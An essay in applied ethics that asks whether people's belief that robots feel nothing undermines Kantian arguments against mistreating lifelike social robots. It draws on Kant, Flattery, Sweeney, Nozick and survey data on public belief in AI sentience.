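# Do Beliefs About Sentience Undermine the Case for Treating Robots Well? The Objection and the Evidence

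## Why might it be wrong to mistreat a robot that feels nothing?

Social robots are machines that engage people socially. Paro, a robotic baby seal, keeps dementia patients company and responds to them much as a pet would; Nao, a small humanoid, engages with autistic children. Sweeney (2022) notes in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* that people also grow attached to machines whose makers did not intend it, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner. But people kick, hit and smash robots too. The owner can complain of the damage, but philosophers and technology ethicists have argued since the 2000s over whether anything else is wrong with such behaviour. The question is hardest for a robot that feels nothing, because then the blows have no victim.

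Much of the debate concerns sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A thermostat registers heat but is not sentient, because it feels nothing. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that mistreating it wrongs the being itself and not only its owner or other people. Many technology ethicists hold that sentience is enough for moral status, according to Flattery in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. A few, including David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, argue that moral status depends on a being's relationships with others rather than on its inner properties. Flattery sets their view aside and concentrates on sentient-like robots, which look and behave like sentient beings whether or not they feel anything. A robot dog that yelps when kicked is sentient-like, but a washing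 machine is not.

The case for protecting sentient robots would be simple, because sentient beings have moral status and a community has reason to protect beings that do. People who expect machines to feel one day and people who think it impossible can both accept this reasoning. They disagree about whether any robot will ever be sentient, which depends on unsettled questions about the nature of mind.

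A third position avoids the dispute. Someone may believe that no machine will ever feel anything, and therefore that no robot will ever have moral status, but still think people should not torment lifelike machines because doing so could make people crueller to one another. The duty is meant to protect people, not the robot. Suppose a man could smash humanoid robots every evening with no effect on how he or anyone else treated people. This argument would give no reason to think he was doing wrong, although he would be doing something terrible if the robots had moral status.

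### Kant and the old dog

The argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who made it about animals. The best-known version is in students' notes from his lectures on ethics. Kant says that when a dog has served its master faithfully for years and grows too old to work, the master ought to look after it until it dies. If he shoots it instead, he breaks no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but he damages his own humanity, which he owes to mankind. Kant adds that whoever is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

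Flattery and Sweeney both quote that wording. In Peter Heath's translation, which *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) reproduces, the man "has his dog shot" and damages his "kindly and humane qualities". The difference is small, but a man who gives the order need not see the dog flinch, so in Heath's version the harm to him may come as much from the ungrateful decision as from the killing.

Kant thinks the master owes the dog nothing because the dog lacks reason. *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature* cites his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, where he holds that every rational being exists as an end in itself and not merely as a means. Since animals lack reason, he classes them as things. Whether a creature can feel makes no difference on this view, so it could suffer terribly and still have no claim of its own on anyone.

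For Kant, cruelty to animals still matters because animals resemble us. He sees a dog's long service as analogous to human merit, and a master who rewards it cultivates the gratitude he owes to people. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* adds the plausible psychological claim that people deal with dogs using the same skills and habits they developed for dealing with other people.

Kant also told his students about William Hogarth's engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751). DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument* summarises them as showing Tom Nero's progression from tormenting animals to murder. Kant also reported that butchers and doctors in England did not sit on juries, because the sight of death had hardened them. The butcher is the more instructive example because he can kill for a living without being cruel, yet Kant evidently thought that repetition alone could harden him.

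Kant also remarked that we can judge a man's heart by his treatment of animals. This is easily confused with the claim that cruelty to animals hardens people. If kicking dogs is only a symptom of a hard heart, that gives the man no reason to stop, because stopping would only make his hard heart more difficult to detect. He has a duty to stop for the sake of other people only if kicking dogs helps to harden him.

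Kant published his own statement of the argument in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) identifies section 17 of the Doctrine of Virtue, its second part, as the only text on the ethics of animals that he authorised. In Mary Gregor's translation, reprinted on the study page *Criticism*, Kant objects that treating animals violently and cruelly dulls a person's "shared feeling of their suffering". This weakens and gradually uproots a natural predisposition that is very useful to morality in relations with other people. He allows people to kill animals quickly and painlessly, and to work them within their strength, but he abhors agonising experiments done merely for speculation when the same end could be reached without them. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* adds, from the lectures, that he opposed killing for sport, and observes that modern readers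 are likely to find these verdicts plausible.

In his lectures, Kant treats duties about animals as indirect duties to mankind, but in his 1797 book he describes them as duties of a human being to himself. Sargentis, in *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, follows Kant's wording and says that our duties *regarding* animals are duties *towards* ourselves, never towards the animals. On the later version, a hermit who will never meet another person arguably still has a reason not to torture his goat, because he would be damaging his own character, whereas his reason looks weak on the earlier version. DRZE likewise cautions that Kant's approach covers more than the danger to other people. However, writers on robots have mostly focused on that danger, which is the part of Kant's thinking that evidence about human behaviour can support or undermine.

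Many readers have found Kant's approach offensive. Arthur Schopenhauer, writing in 1840, called such propositions "revolting and abominable" because they treat sympathy for animals only as practice for sympathy towards humans. This is a serious complaint about dogs, but it doesn't apply to a robot that feels nothing, because the robot has no suffering for the argument to disregard. In this one respect, Kant's reasoning suits robots better than the animals he devised it for.

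### Did Kant think that the dog could feel?

The comparison with robots depends partly on what Kant believed about animals, and Flattery's paper is inconsistent on this point. It mentions "Kant's claim that animals are not sentient" in one paragraph, then says in the next that Kant grants they are sentient but not rationally autonomous.

Kant's writings favour the second reading. A man can lose his shared feeling of animals' suffering only if animals suffer, and the requirement that they be killed painlessly would be pointless if they felt no pain. In works on other subjects, Kant also rejects René Descartes's proposal that animals are nothing more than machines. Naragon collects these passages in *Kant on Descartes and the Brutes*, from lecture notes of the early 1760s to the *Critique of Judgment* of 1790. In the *Critique*, Kant argues by analogy that because animals produce effects similar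 to ours, we may rightly conclude that they too act in accordance with representations, which are mental states that no mere machine could have. Naragon finds that Kant also attributes feelings and desires to animals. According to Newton (2020), in *Kant on animal and human pleasure*, any animal compares things by whether they promote its vital powers, which is pleasure, or hinder them, which is displeasure.

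Kant several times denied that animals are conscious, which seems to imply that they cannot feel, since sentience requires conscious experience. Naragon argues that Kant used the word *Bewußtsein* (consciousness) inconsistently, sometimes for awareness of representations and sometimes for the more demanding capacity of inner sense. Kant denied that animals have inner sense, but Naragon thinks he likely allowed them consciousness in some more limited way. This is a reconstruction, since Kant never spells it out. Still, given the 1797 passage, the much better reading is that Kant thought dogs can feel.

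Kant built his argument around animals that he believed could feel. A robot that only seems sentient is closer to Descartes's animal-machine, which yelps but feels nothing, and Kant did not think that any such animal existed. He did discuss objects that plainly have no feelings. In a lecture quoted by Guyer (1991) in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, he says that destructiveness is immoral because what one man has no use for may still be useful to someone else. That reason would protect a robot about as much as it protects furniture. A stronger argument for treating robots well would have to show that a lifelike robot affects the people around it more as a dog does than as furniture does.

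### From animals to robots

Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics, made the best-known attempt to answer this question in 2016. She took Kant to mean that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves, and held that this "logically extends" to robotic companions. To support the claim about animals, she cited abuse-reporting laws in many American states, which recognise that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together. She proposed that legislators consider protecting social robots from harm.

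Susan Leigh Anderson drew a similar lesson from Kant in 2011. In a passage that Flattery quotes, she wrote that ethical laws must require respect even for entities without moral standing if there is "any chance" that behaviour towards humans would otherwise suffer. She added that the argument grows stronger the more a machine resembles a human being in function or appearance. This useful point explains why people don't worry about mistreating welding arms. But her threshold is much too low, because competitive sport and long commutes also have some chance of making people nastier.

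In 2009, David Levy offered a different version of the argument, based on the example adults set. He expected people to regard humanlike robots with affection, and he worried that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might come to accept the same treatment of human beings. Sweeney rightly separates this from Kant's concern, which was desensitisation. Desensitisation changes the person who does the hitting, while a bad example changes whoever is watching, so a ban on public cruelty might prevent the second without preventing the first. Levy wrote that animals can suffer and robots cannot, and he therefore rejected the analogy with animal rights as unsound.

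Flattery gives the reasoning its most exact form. The Indirect Animals Argument, lightly reworded, runs as follows:

1. If people regularly treat animals badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing what would make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating animals badly.

The Indirect Robots Argument puts sentient-like robots in the animals' place:

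1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing what would make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

Flattery defines treating something "badly" as treating it in ways that would be morally wrong if it had moral status. This definition lets Flattery describe a robot as treated badly without assuming that anyone can wrong a robot. The word "regularly" also departs from Kant, whose example is a single act, the killing of an old dog. The first premise covers most people rather than everyone because moral responses vary.

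The second premise is a moral claim, worded identically in both arguments. Flattery assumes it, as an obligation that other considerations can outweigh. Few people would dispute it in that form, and it doesn't depend on what animals or robots are like. But the strength of such an obligation depends on how great the danger is. If kicking a robot dog for an hour made unkindness to people very slightly more likely, the conclusion would still follow, but it would hardly justify a law. Flattery takes the conclusion to support rights for robots, in the broad sense of protections that a community establishes through laws or firm social norms, and that further step requires a larger effect.

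The rest of the argument depends on the first premise, which is an empirical claim about habits. This premise is independent of Kant's ethics, so a person could accept either one without the other. Flattery sets out three things that would have to be true of human psychology. Encounters with sentient-like robots would have to trigger moral reactions, which are immediate responses such as pity or reluctance to harm. Regularly suppressing those reactions would have to weaken them. They would also have to be the same reactions that help people behave decently towards others, or at least be connected with them. Flattery's example for animals is a person who regularly kicks stray dogs despite perceiving their pain, and who gradually loses some of his aversion to causing pain in general.

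It is easy to believe that cruelty to dogs carries over to other kinds of being, but the claim still needs evidence. Extending the argument to robots also assumes that people can practise cruelty on something they believe feels nothing. Unlike someone who kicks a stray dog and thinks he is hurting it, someone who kicks a robot dog may be quite sure he is hurting nothing, and critics of the argument doubt that he is then practising cruelty at all.

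## What does the objection from beliefs about sentience claim?

The simplest reply to anyone who compares robots with dogs is the sentience objection, which says that dogs suffer and robots don't. Levy gave this as his reason for rejecting the comparison, and Deborah Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) built a longer case on it in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*. They grant that animals and robots have a lot in common. ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary from a research project that Johnson worked on, mentions that people can train both, grow attached to both, and be helped or harmed by both. But Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that animals are a misleading guide to how people should treat robots, because an animal is an organism that feels and a robot is a machine that doesn't.

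They make the claim about future robots as well as present ones. In passages that the philosopher John Danaher quotes in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, they allow that future machines might have states people equate with suffering, but they consider such talk only metaphorical. Danaher thinks they dismiss the idea too quickly. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so behaviour is the best evidence of them, and a robot that behaved just like a sentient animal would give people the same grounds for believing it has feelings. This dispute about moral status is serious, but the Indirect Robots Argument doesn't depend on how it is resolved, because its defenders grant that robots feel nothing.

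Flattery answers the sentience objection by arguing that Kant's argument was never based on animal suffering. Kant objects to cruelty because of what it does to the cruel person. Suppose a man kicks what he takes to be a stray dog, but it is actually a convincing robot. Nothing suffers, but if kicking strays hardens people, this kick hardens him as much as any other, because the missing pain makes no difference to anything he sees, hears or thinks. Now suppose he stamps on what he takes to be a clockwork mouse, but it is a live one. The mouse suffers, yet it is hard to see how its pain could harden him if he never finds out. Whether the victim feels anything can affect his habits only through what goes on in his own mind.

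Johnson and Verdicchio make better use of the difference between robots and dogs when they discuss remedies. If cruelty to humanoid robots did make people crueller, a community could require robots to look less human and show no signs of suffering, and still leave people free to hit them. Nobody can redesign dogs that way, and the harm to dogs is a separate reason to ban cruelty to them. Anyone drafting a law should take this argument seriously. But Johnson and Verdicchio assume here, for the sake of argument, that cruelty to robots carries over to people, so their argument gives no reason to doubt that claim.

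### From sentience to belief

The clockwork mouse example suggests a way to repair the objection. The man's belief that he was stamping on a toy protected his character, and someone who kicks a robot dog usually knows that it is a robot. So the objector can appeal to what people believe animals and robots are like, rather than to what they are actually like.

Flattery's answer leaves room for this objection. It describes the habits that carry over to humans as based "in some sense" on people's perception that animals are sentient. But perceiving a dog's pain can mean noticing that it yelps and cowers, or taking it to be in pain. People nearly always do both with a real dog, but they can notice a robot dog's yelp and be sure that it feels no pain. It is then unclear whether they have perceived what the argument requires.

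Sweeney briefly stated the belief version in 2022. She writes that people believe pain causes an animal's pain behaviour, but "we do not believe this of the pain-like behaviour of social robots". She adds the stronger claim that people explicitly believe the opposite. Someone who has never wondered whether snails feel anything lacks the belief that they do, but might still handle a snail gently in case it does. A settled belief that a robot feels nothing removes that reason for caution. Relying on the settled belief strengthens Sweeney's objection, but also means that it doesn't cover people who are merely unsure.

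Sweeney presents this as an extra difficulty for Darling, on top of her own doubts about whether cruelty to animals causes cruelty to people. She doesn't explain at that point why the belief should matter to habits. She comes closest to explaining this later, when she considers whether robots could serve as practice for hurting people. She imagines a robot that teaches self-defence, weighted so that it takes a blow as a person would. A student could learn the techniques on it but would find a human opponent entirely different, with soft flesh, slippery skin and warmth. Engineers may one day remove these physical differences, but Sweeney thinks an emotional difference could remain, because hurting a person feels very unlike hitting something you believe cannot feel pain. Practice on the robot would therefore not prepare the student emotionally for harming a living thing.

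She adds that people probably have more reason to fear someone who thoughtlessly kills an insect at home than someone who needlessly damages a social robot. A lifelike robot shows much more behaviour that people recognise as pain than an insect does, so anyone who shares Sweeney's fear must be judging by what the victim is, or what the killer believes it is, rather than by how it behaves. But plenty of gentle people swat flies, and she gives no evidence that they are more dangerous than people who smash robots.

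Sweeney limits her objection to present circumstances, in which she thinks people generally don't believe that social robots feel pain. She accepts that if this changed, the case for robot rights would need to be reconsidered. Her objection depends on what people believe, whether or not they are right, so it would no longer hold if most people came to believe mistakenly that robots suffer. It also depends on what each individual believes. If a dementia patient who was convinced that Paro feels pain took to hitting it, the objection wouldn't apply to her, even if everyone else knew that Paro feels nothing. She would be in the same position as the man who kicks a robot and thinks it is a dog.

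In describing the objection, Flattery mistakenly infers that "we" will not believe robots to be sentient from the fact that advocates of the Indirect Robots Argument start from that assumption. But the argument concerns how most people would behave, and most people have never heard of it. Researchers can use surveys to find out whether the public disbelieves in robot feelings, but they can't infer it from the starting assumptions of a few philosophers.

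In *Vet Ethics*, a column on whether anyone can be cruel to a robot pet, Simon Coghlan describes much the same objection. On this objection, cruelty to robots seems unlikely to harden anyone to suffering, because people recognise that robots cannot feel pleasure or pain. He suggests that Darling's supporters could reply that increasingly realistic robots will fool people, perhaps subconsciously. In doing so, they would accept that cruelty to a robot can carry over only if people in some way take the robot to be sentient, even if they don't know they are doing so. They could instead make the bolder claim that nobody has to be fooled, as Flattery does.

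### How belief might keep habits apart

Flattery sees two ways in which beliefs about sentience could keep cruelty to robots from affecting how people treat others. People might have separate habits for beings they believe are sentient and beings they don't. Or they might have a single habit that produces different behaviour depending on whether they believe a being is sentient.

A technician who crashes cars into dummies for a living would still be safe to drive home under either of two accounts of habit. If people have separate habits, years of work have given him a habit of driving at dummies that doesn't affect how he drives near people. If they have a single habit that depends on what they believe, he has the same habit as other drivers, which is to brake when he thinks there is a person in the road. He never thinks so at work, so his job doesn't weaken that habit.

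Flattery doesn't choose between these accounts, since either would undermine the analogy with animals, but they lead to different predictions. If there is a single habit and disbelief switches it off, people who are sure that a robot feels nothing should feel little or no reluctance to hurt it. Evidence that they are reluctant would count heavily against this account. It would count much less against the idea of separate habits, because reluctance to hurt a robot might belong with the feelings people have for dolls and film characters. Sweeney's own theory, that people respond to a social robot as an embodied fictional character, fits this idea well. If the habits are separate, the technician might wince at every crash for a year and then stop, without caring any less about pedestrians.

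### Nozick's baseball

Robert Nozick raised a similar doubt about animals nearly fifty years before Sweeney's paper, in *Constraints and Animals*, a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks whether it would be all right to snap your fingers to music if you knew that doing so would somehow kill 10,000 contented cows. Some people say such acts are wrong because they brutalise the person who does them and make him more likely to kill people. Nozick calls this carry-over "moral spillover" and can't see why it should happen. If it is perfectly all right in itself to do anything to animals, he argues, then a person who keeps the line between animals and people in mind as he acts should be able to kill animals without becoming more dangerous to people.

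Nozick asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. He also asks whether, because he enjoys hitting a baseball squarely, he is much more likely to do the same to someone's head. He can understand that people differ from baseballs, and he asks, "doesn't this understanding stop the spillover?"

Kant had used butchers to support the opposite conclusion, reporting that English juries excluded them. Nozick's comparison is more careful because it allows for butchers having knives to hand, but he gives no figures. Murder is also a poor measure of what worried Kant, because a butcher could become slower to pity a defendant without ever killing anyone.

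The baseball is an even less useful test. It doesn't yelp or try to get away, so nobody has to overcome any reluctance to hit it. Whether someone thinks belief or lifelike behaviour governs people's habits, they would expect batting to be harmless. A robot dog is a better test because it behaves as if it feels, while its owner believes that it doesn't.

Nozick's argument also depends on a belief about moral status rather than sentience. He assumes that cows can suffer. The person he imagines could know this and still think that animals don't count morally, and Nozick expects this moral conviction to stop the spillover. (He himself thinks animals count for something. He wants to show that spillover is a poor explanation of why people shouldn't kill them.) If he is right, a convinced Kantian could torment dogs without any risk to people, so Kant's argument already fails for dogs, whether or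 not anyone applies it to robots.

The belief objection doesn't need to claim this much. To accept Kant's argument for dogs but reject it for robots, an objector has to say that people who think dogs don't count can still become hardened by hurting them, while people who think robots don't feel won't become hardened by mistreating them. This is somewhat plausible, because someone who kicks a dog must disregard pain he believes is real, even if he thinks the dog doesn't count, while someone who kicks a robot he thinks can't feel has no such pain to disregard. But this is a psychological claim, and it needs evidence as much as Kant's does.

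Nozick says that whether spillover takes place is an empirical question. He finds spillover puzzling "at least among readers of this essay", whom he describes as sophisticated people capable of drawing distinctions and acting on them. People must also keep the distinction in mind while they act, which young children and people who are angry or drunk often fail to do. An argument about what most people would be like in a world full of robots can't assume that they would all behave like Nozick's readers.

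### The objection in steps

The belief objection runs as follows:

1. People believe that animals can feel pain, and they believe that robots cannot.
2. People's explicit beliefs about whether a being is sentient govern their moral reactions and habits toward it.
3. So habits that people form by mistreating animals can carry over to humans, but habits that they form by mistreating robots stay with robots.
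4. So the Indirect Animals Argument is not a good model for the Indirect Robots Argument.

An explicit belief is what a person would sincerely state on reflection, such as "this robot feels nothing". Most people would plausibly say this about today's robots, though that needs checking. The claim that such beliefs *govern* reactions and habits is more doubtful. Nearly everyone would agree that they have some influence. A woman who hears sobbing through the wall stops worrying when she realises it comes from her neighbour's television. But if disbelief only reduces the carry-over from robots, their owners' habits still extend beyond robots to some degree. The third step follows only if disbelief stops the carry-over completely or almost completely.

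Even if belief did govern how people react to other beings, some habits depend more on a person's own state than on the victim. A man who hits his robot whenever he loses his temper may be learning to hit whatever is nearest when he is angry, largely regardless of whether he thinks the robot is sentient. The belief objection is stronger against the hardening that Kant described, in which a person overrides his pity until it fades, than against a habit that never involved pity.

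An objector who can't show that habits people form with robots stay confined to robots can make a weaker claim. As long as beliefs about sentience might make a large difference, nobody can safely infer the effects of cruelty to robots from the effects of cruelty to dogs, so the Indirect Robots Argument needs its own evidence. Danaher takes a similar view on Philosophical Disquisitions. He thinks the comparison with animals is probably superfluous, because evidence about robots will presumably have to settle whether cruelty to them carries over. He also expects that evidence to be very difficult to get, which helps explain why people keep returning to the comparison.

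### Flattery's reply

Flattery denies that belief has this much control over moral reactions. In several experiments, and in public protests about the rough treatment of particular robots, people seem to have felt pity, anger or reluctance on behalf of machines that they almost certainly believed to be insentient. Flattery infers that moral reactions respond mainly to behaviour that looks sentient, and less to considered beliefs about whether the machine can feel. A plausible reason is that people don't have time to deliberate about every encounter that might matter morally, so they need responses that work without deliberation. For example, a man who sees a child fall off a wall reacts without first considering the evidence that she has a mind.

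Flattery criticises researchers who infer from people's empathy for a robot that they must to some extent think it is alive. According to Flattery, a woman can wince when someone kicks a robot dog and still know that it is a machine.

For most of the discussion, Flattery claims only that reactions are "not as sensitive" to belief as they are to behaviour. Later the paper describes defenders of the argument as assuming a causal link that "has nothing to do with our beliefs" about robot sentience. This second claim is much stronger, and evidence that people pity robots doesn't support it. Someone may feel a slight pang when a robot dog yelps and a much worse one when a real dog does, and belief could explain much of the difference.

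A more serious problem is that the evidence is about reactions, while the Indirect Robots Argument depends on a claim about habits. Even if beliefs about sentience had no effect on someone's initial pity for a robot, they could still affect whether suppressing that pity weakens it, and whether any weakening extends to pity for people.

A new nurse may wince whenever she gives a child an injection, but suppress the reaction until, after hundreds of injections, it fades. Few people would expect her to become rougher with her own children. She has presumably learned only not to wince when an injection is doing good, and her beliefs about the injections helped determine what she learned. Someone who hits robots while thinking that they are just machines might likewise learn to disregard only the cries of machines. This is just a possibility, but it is compatible with everything Flattery says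 about reactions, and Flattery reports no known study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly.

The same gap affects Flattery's answer to a related objection, which draws on Robert Sparrow's work on sexual violence against robots. On Sparrow's principle, doing something to a robot makes a person more likely to do it to a sentient being only if the act represents doing it to a sentient being. A man who smashed robots without representing people or animals to himself would therefore not become more likely to hurt them. Flattery replies with a dilemma. If people unconsciously represent sentient beings whenever they deal with lifelike robots, the man can't avoid the danger by taking care what he thinks about. If they don't, the experiments show that moral reactions occur without any such representation, and Flattery concludes that the principle seems false. That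 conclusion doesn't follow, because the principle is about what people become more likely to do, and someone could feel sorry for a robot even if smashing it wouldn't make him more likely to hurt a person.

### An invented example with numbers

Some made-up numbers help to show what the two sides disagree about. Let *w* stand for the weight of belief, from 0 (belief makes no difference) to 1 (nothing else does), and suppose that

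Carry-over = *w* × (believed sentient) + (1 − *w*) × (likeness in behaviour).

Carry-over runs from 0, when mistreating a being has no effect on how someone treats people, to 1, when it has the greatest possible effect. "Believed sentient" is 1 if the person thinks the being can feel and 0 otherwise. "Likeness in behaviour" runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the being behaves like a human. For example, a dog might have a likeness of 0.6 and a robot dog 0.5. If the person thinks only the real dog can feel and *w* is 0.8, carry-over is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 for the dog and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the robot dog.

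| Weight of belief (*w*) | Dog | Robot dog | Robot dog as a share of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 59% |

At full strength, the belief objection sets *w* at 1, so kicking the robot dog has no effect however convincingly it yelps. Flattery's boldest wording sets *w* at 0, which would give kicking the dog an effect of 0.6 and kicking the robot dog 0.5. Few people would defend either extreme, and values in between weaken the analogy without destroying it. At 0.8, kicking the robot dog has about a ninth of the effect of kicking the dog. With these likeness scores, it has at least half the effect only if *w* is below about 0.29.

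The formula also assumes that belief and likeness contribute separately and can be added. If disbelief instead cancels the effect of likeness, multiplying them would be better, and the robot dog would score 0 however lifelike it was.

The value of *w* could also differ between reactions and habits. It could be 0.2 for reactions, so that people feel real pity for a robot they know to be a machine, and 0.8 for habits, so that overriding the pity has very little effect on how they treat one another. An experiment that measures pity for robots would help to estimate *w* for reactions. But Flattery's argument also depends on *w* being low for habits, and testing that would require a study of how people treat one another after they have mistreated robots.

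## Do people in fact believe that robots and AI systems feel nothing?

The belief objection starts from a claim about public opinion. Sweeney limits the claim to present circumstances, in which "humans generally do not believe that social robots experience pain", and cites no survey to support it. This wording is weaker than her statement that people explicitly believe a robot's pain behaviour is not caused by pain, because someone who has no idea whether robots feel anything fits the first description but not the second. Surveys that let people answer "not sure" give some idea of how many people are in this position.

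### What adults say

The Sentience Institute has surveyed American adults about AI and sentience since 2021. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis asked 1,099 people, recruited to match the national population, whether sentient robots or AIs already exist and whether they are possible. They put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website many researchers use to find participants (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026).

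| Question and sample | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots/AIs exist? National sample | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Do sentient robots/AIs exist? Prolific sample | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| Are sentient robots/AIs possible? National sample | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Are sentient robots/AIs possible? Prolific sample | 41% | 25% | 34% |

In the national sample, 83% did not say that sentient machines exist, so Sweeney's weaker claim looks right. But only 45% denied that they do. If the objection depends on people having a settled belief that robots feel nothing, fewer than half of American adults held that belief, according to this survey.

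The figures probably understate how many people are sure that a particular robot feels nothing. To answer "no", someone had to rule out feeling in every existing robot and AI system. Someone who was certain that his robot vacuum cleaner feels nothing, but unsure about what some laboratory has built, would have to answer "not sure". Anyone who answered "no" should, to be consistent, say the same of any given robot, so 45% is a minimum. The survey can't show how much higher the figure is for a robot dog.

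Nearly half of the national sample reported none of the listed experiences with robots or AIs, such as having a conversation with one. Only 4% had seen someone abuse a robot in person, and 13% had seen it in a GIF or other visual media. Respondents were mostly giving their opinion of machines in general, and they might say something different about a robot in front of them.

The Prolific sample was more sceptical than the national sample and more familiar with AI. Of the Prolific participants, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. Familiarity might make people surer that machines feel nothing, but the two samples also differed in education, politics and religion. The Prolific participants also showed less moral concern for AI, and the measured differences between the samples explained only about 4% of that gap. Pauketat and colleagues note that much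 research on attitudes to digital minds relies on Prolific, whose participants may be more convinced than the general public that machines feel nothing.

Opinion on whether sentient machines exist seems to have changed little. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which covers the institute's 2021 and 2023 rounds, reports that 18.8% of respondents answered "yes", 42.2% "no" and 39.0% "not sure". *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a growing public readiness to regard current technology as conscious, and cites a figure of around 20% for American adults who think sentient AI already exists. Responses to the institute's question don't show such growth, although its researchers did find that people attributed more mental capacities to AI in 2023 than in 2021. People can attribute more mental capacities to machines without believing that any of them can feel. These figures may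 soon be out of date, because the institute ran another round in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

### Chatbots and robot dogs

The institute's question covers robots and AI systems together, so the answers are hard to apply to an argument about kicking robots. Someone might answer "yes" because a chatbot seems to understand her, but still think that a robot dog feels nothing. Someone else might find a whimpering robot more convincing than a chatbot's text. The 17% who answered "yes" therefore may not all think that a robot dog suffers.

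Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans specifically about ChatGPT. Most attributed at least some possibility of subjective experience to it, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it sounds, because that majority includes people who think there is only a very small chance that ChatGPT feels something, and it would be odd to say they believe that it does.

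Asking people for probabilities makes this clearer. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024, along with 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. They counted a system as having subjective experience if it perceives or feels things from a point of view of its own. Some participants estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed already, or would exist by a given date. The median answers were as follows:

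| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Exists now (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Exists by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Exists by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Will never exist | 25% | 10% |

The typical member of the public thus thought it very unlikely that any current system had experiences, but didn't rule it out. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably tick either "no" or "not sure" in the Sentience Institute's survey, so many of its unsure respondents may be close to disbelief. But the public's mean answer was 16%, far above the median, because a minority gave much higher probabilities. The definition is also broader than sentience, since it includes a system that saw colours but never felt pleasure or pain. People who answered consistently would therefore give sentience the same probability or a lower one.

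For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners in 2025 whether AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. About half of all respondents strongly rejected both ideas. Their denial covers future models as well as present ones, but anyone who agreed might have been thinking only of future models. Loakman and Lin recruited partly through university mailing lists and Reddit, and most respondents were European. The results suggest that firm disbelief is common outside the United States, but they can't show how common it is in any country's population.

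None of these surveys covers a lifelike robot that cries out when someone hits it. The objection doesn't need data on such robots if it relies on a comparison, because then it only requires that people see a large difference between dogs and robots. There is better evidence for that difference. *AI and Consciousness*, citing work by Ladak and Caviola, notes that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things. An objector can accept that many people are unsure whether robots feel anything and still point out that they are much surer that dogs do.

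### How long the belief might last

Sweeney's restriction to present circumstances may soon become important. In the forecasts, the public's median probability rises from 5% to 30% within ten years, which suggests that many people expect to change their minds about AI. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, write that many people think AI could never be conscious. But in the Sentience Institute's national sample, only a quarter said that sentient machines are impossible. As long as those people held that view, the objection would apply to them however robots developed.

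Seeing AI systems do work that people associate with a mind could also change opinions. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no such majority among the AI researchers. Suppose a man holds the public's majority view and then spends a year confiding in an AI therapist that he thinks does the job well. He must either give up the view or conclude that the system has experiences. If he similarly concludes that a robot has experiences, including pain, the belief objection no longer applies to how he treats it, even if he is mistaken.

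### What children say

David Levy worried about children who watch their parents hit a robot, so surveys of adults don't address his concern directly. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012), in *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"*, studied 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that the researchers secretly controlled. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put Robovie in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings. Most also thought it deserved fair treatment, though they saw nothing wrong with buying and selling it. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to think it had a mind.

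It would be a mistake to set these answers beside the adult surveys and conclude that children believe in robot feelings and adults don't. The children had just heard a robot say it was scared, whereas the adults were answering a general question, and some adults might have said the same after meeting Robovie. The difference between the age groups is better evidence, because all the children went through the same events. It suggests that belief in a robot's feelings weakens as children grow up, although many 15-year-olds still held it. (Whether a child who says that a robot has feelings fully believes it is a further question.)

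In *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016), Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Many said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing, and about half believed that the robot could perceive the abuse. The sample is very small, and believing that a robot perceives a blow is not the same as believing that it suffers. But the study shows that some young children abuse a robot without regarding it as a mere object, and the belief objection is hardest to apply to them.

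Sweeney replies to Levy that children who see their parents hit a crashed laptop don't conclude that hitting people is acceptable. They would draw that lesson from a robot's mistreatment, she argues, only if they saw the robot as like a human being in at least some respects. This condition is reasonable, but the children who met Robovie seem to satisfy it, because they credited the robot with feelings and thought it could be treated unfairly. A father may know that the household robot feels nothing when he kicks it, but that doesn't protect his daughter from his example if she thinks he is hurting it.

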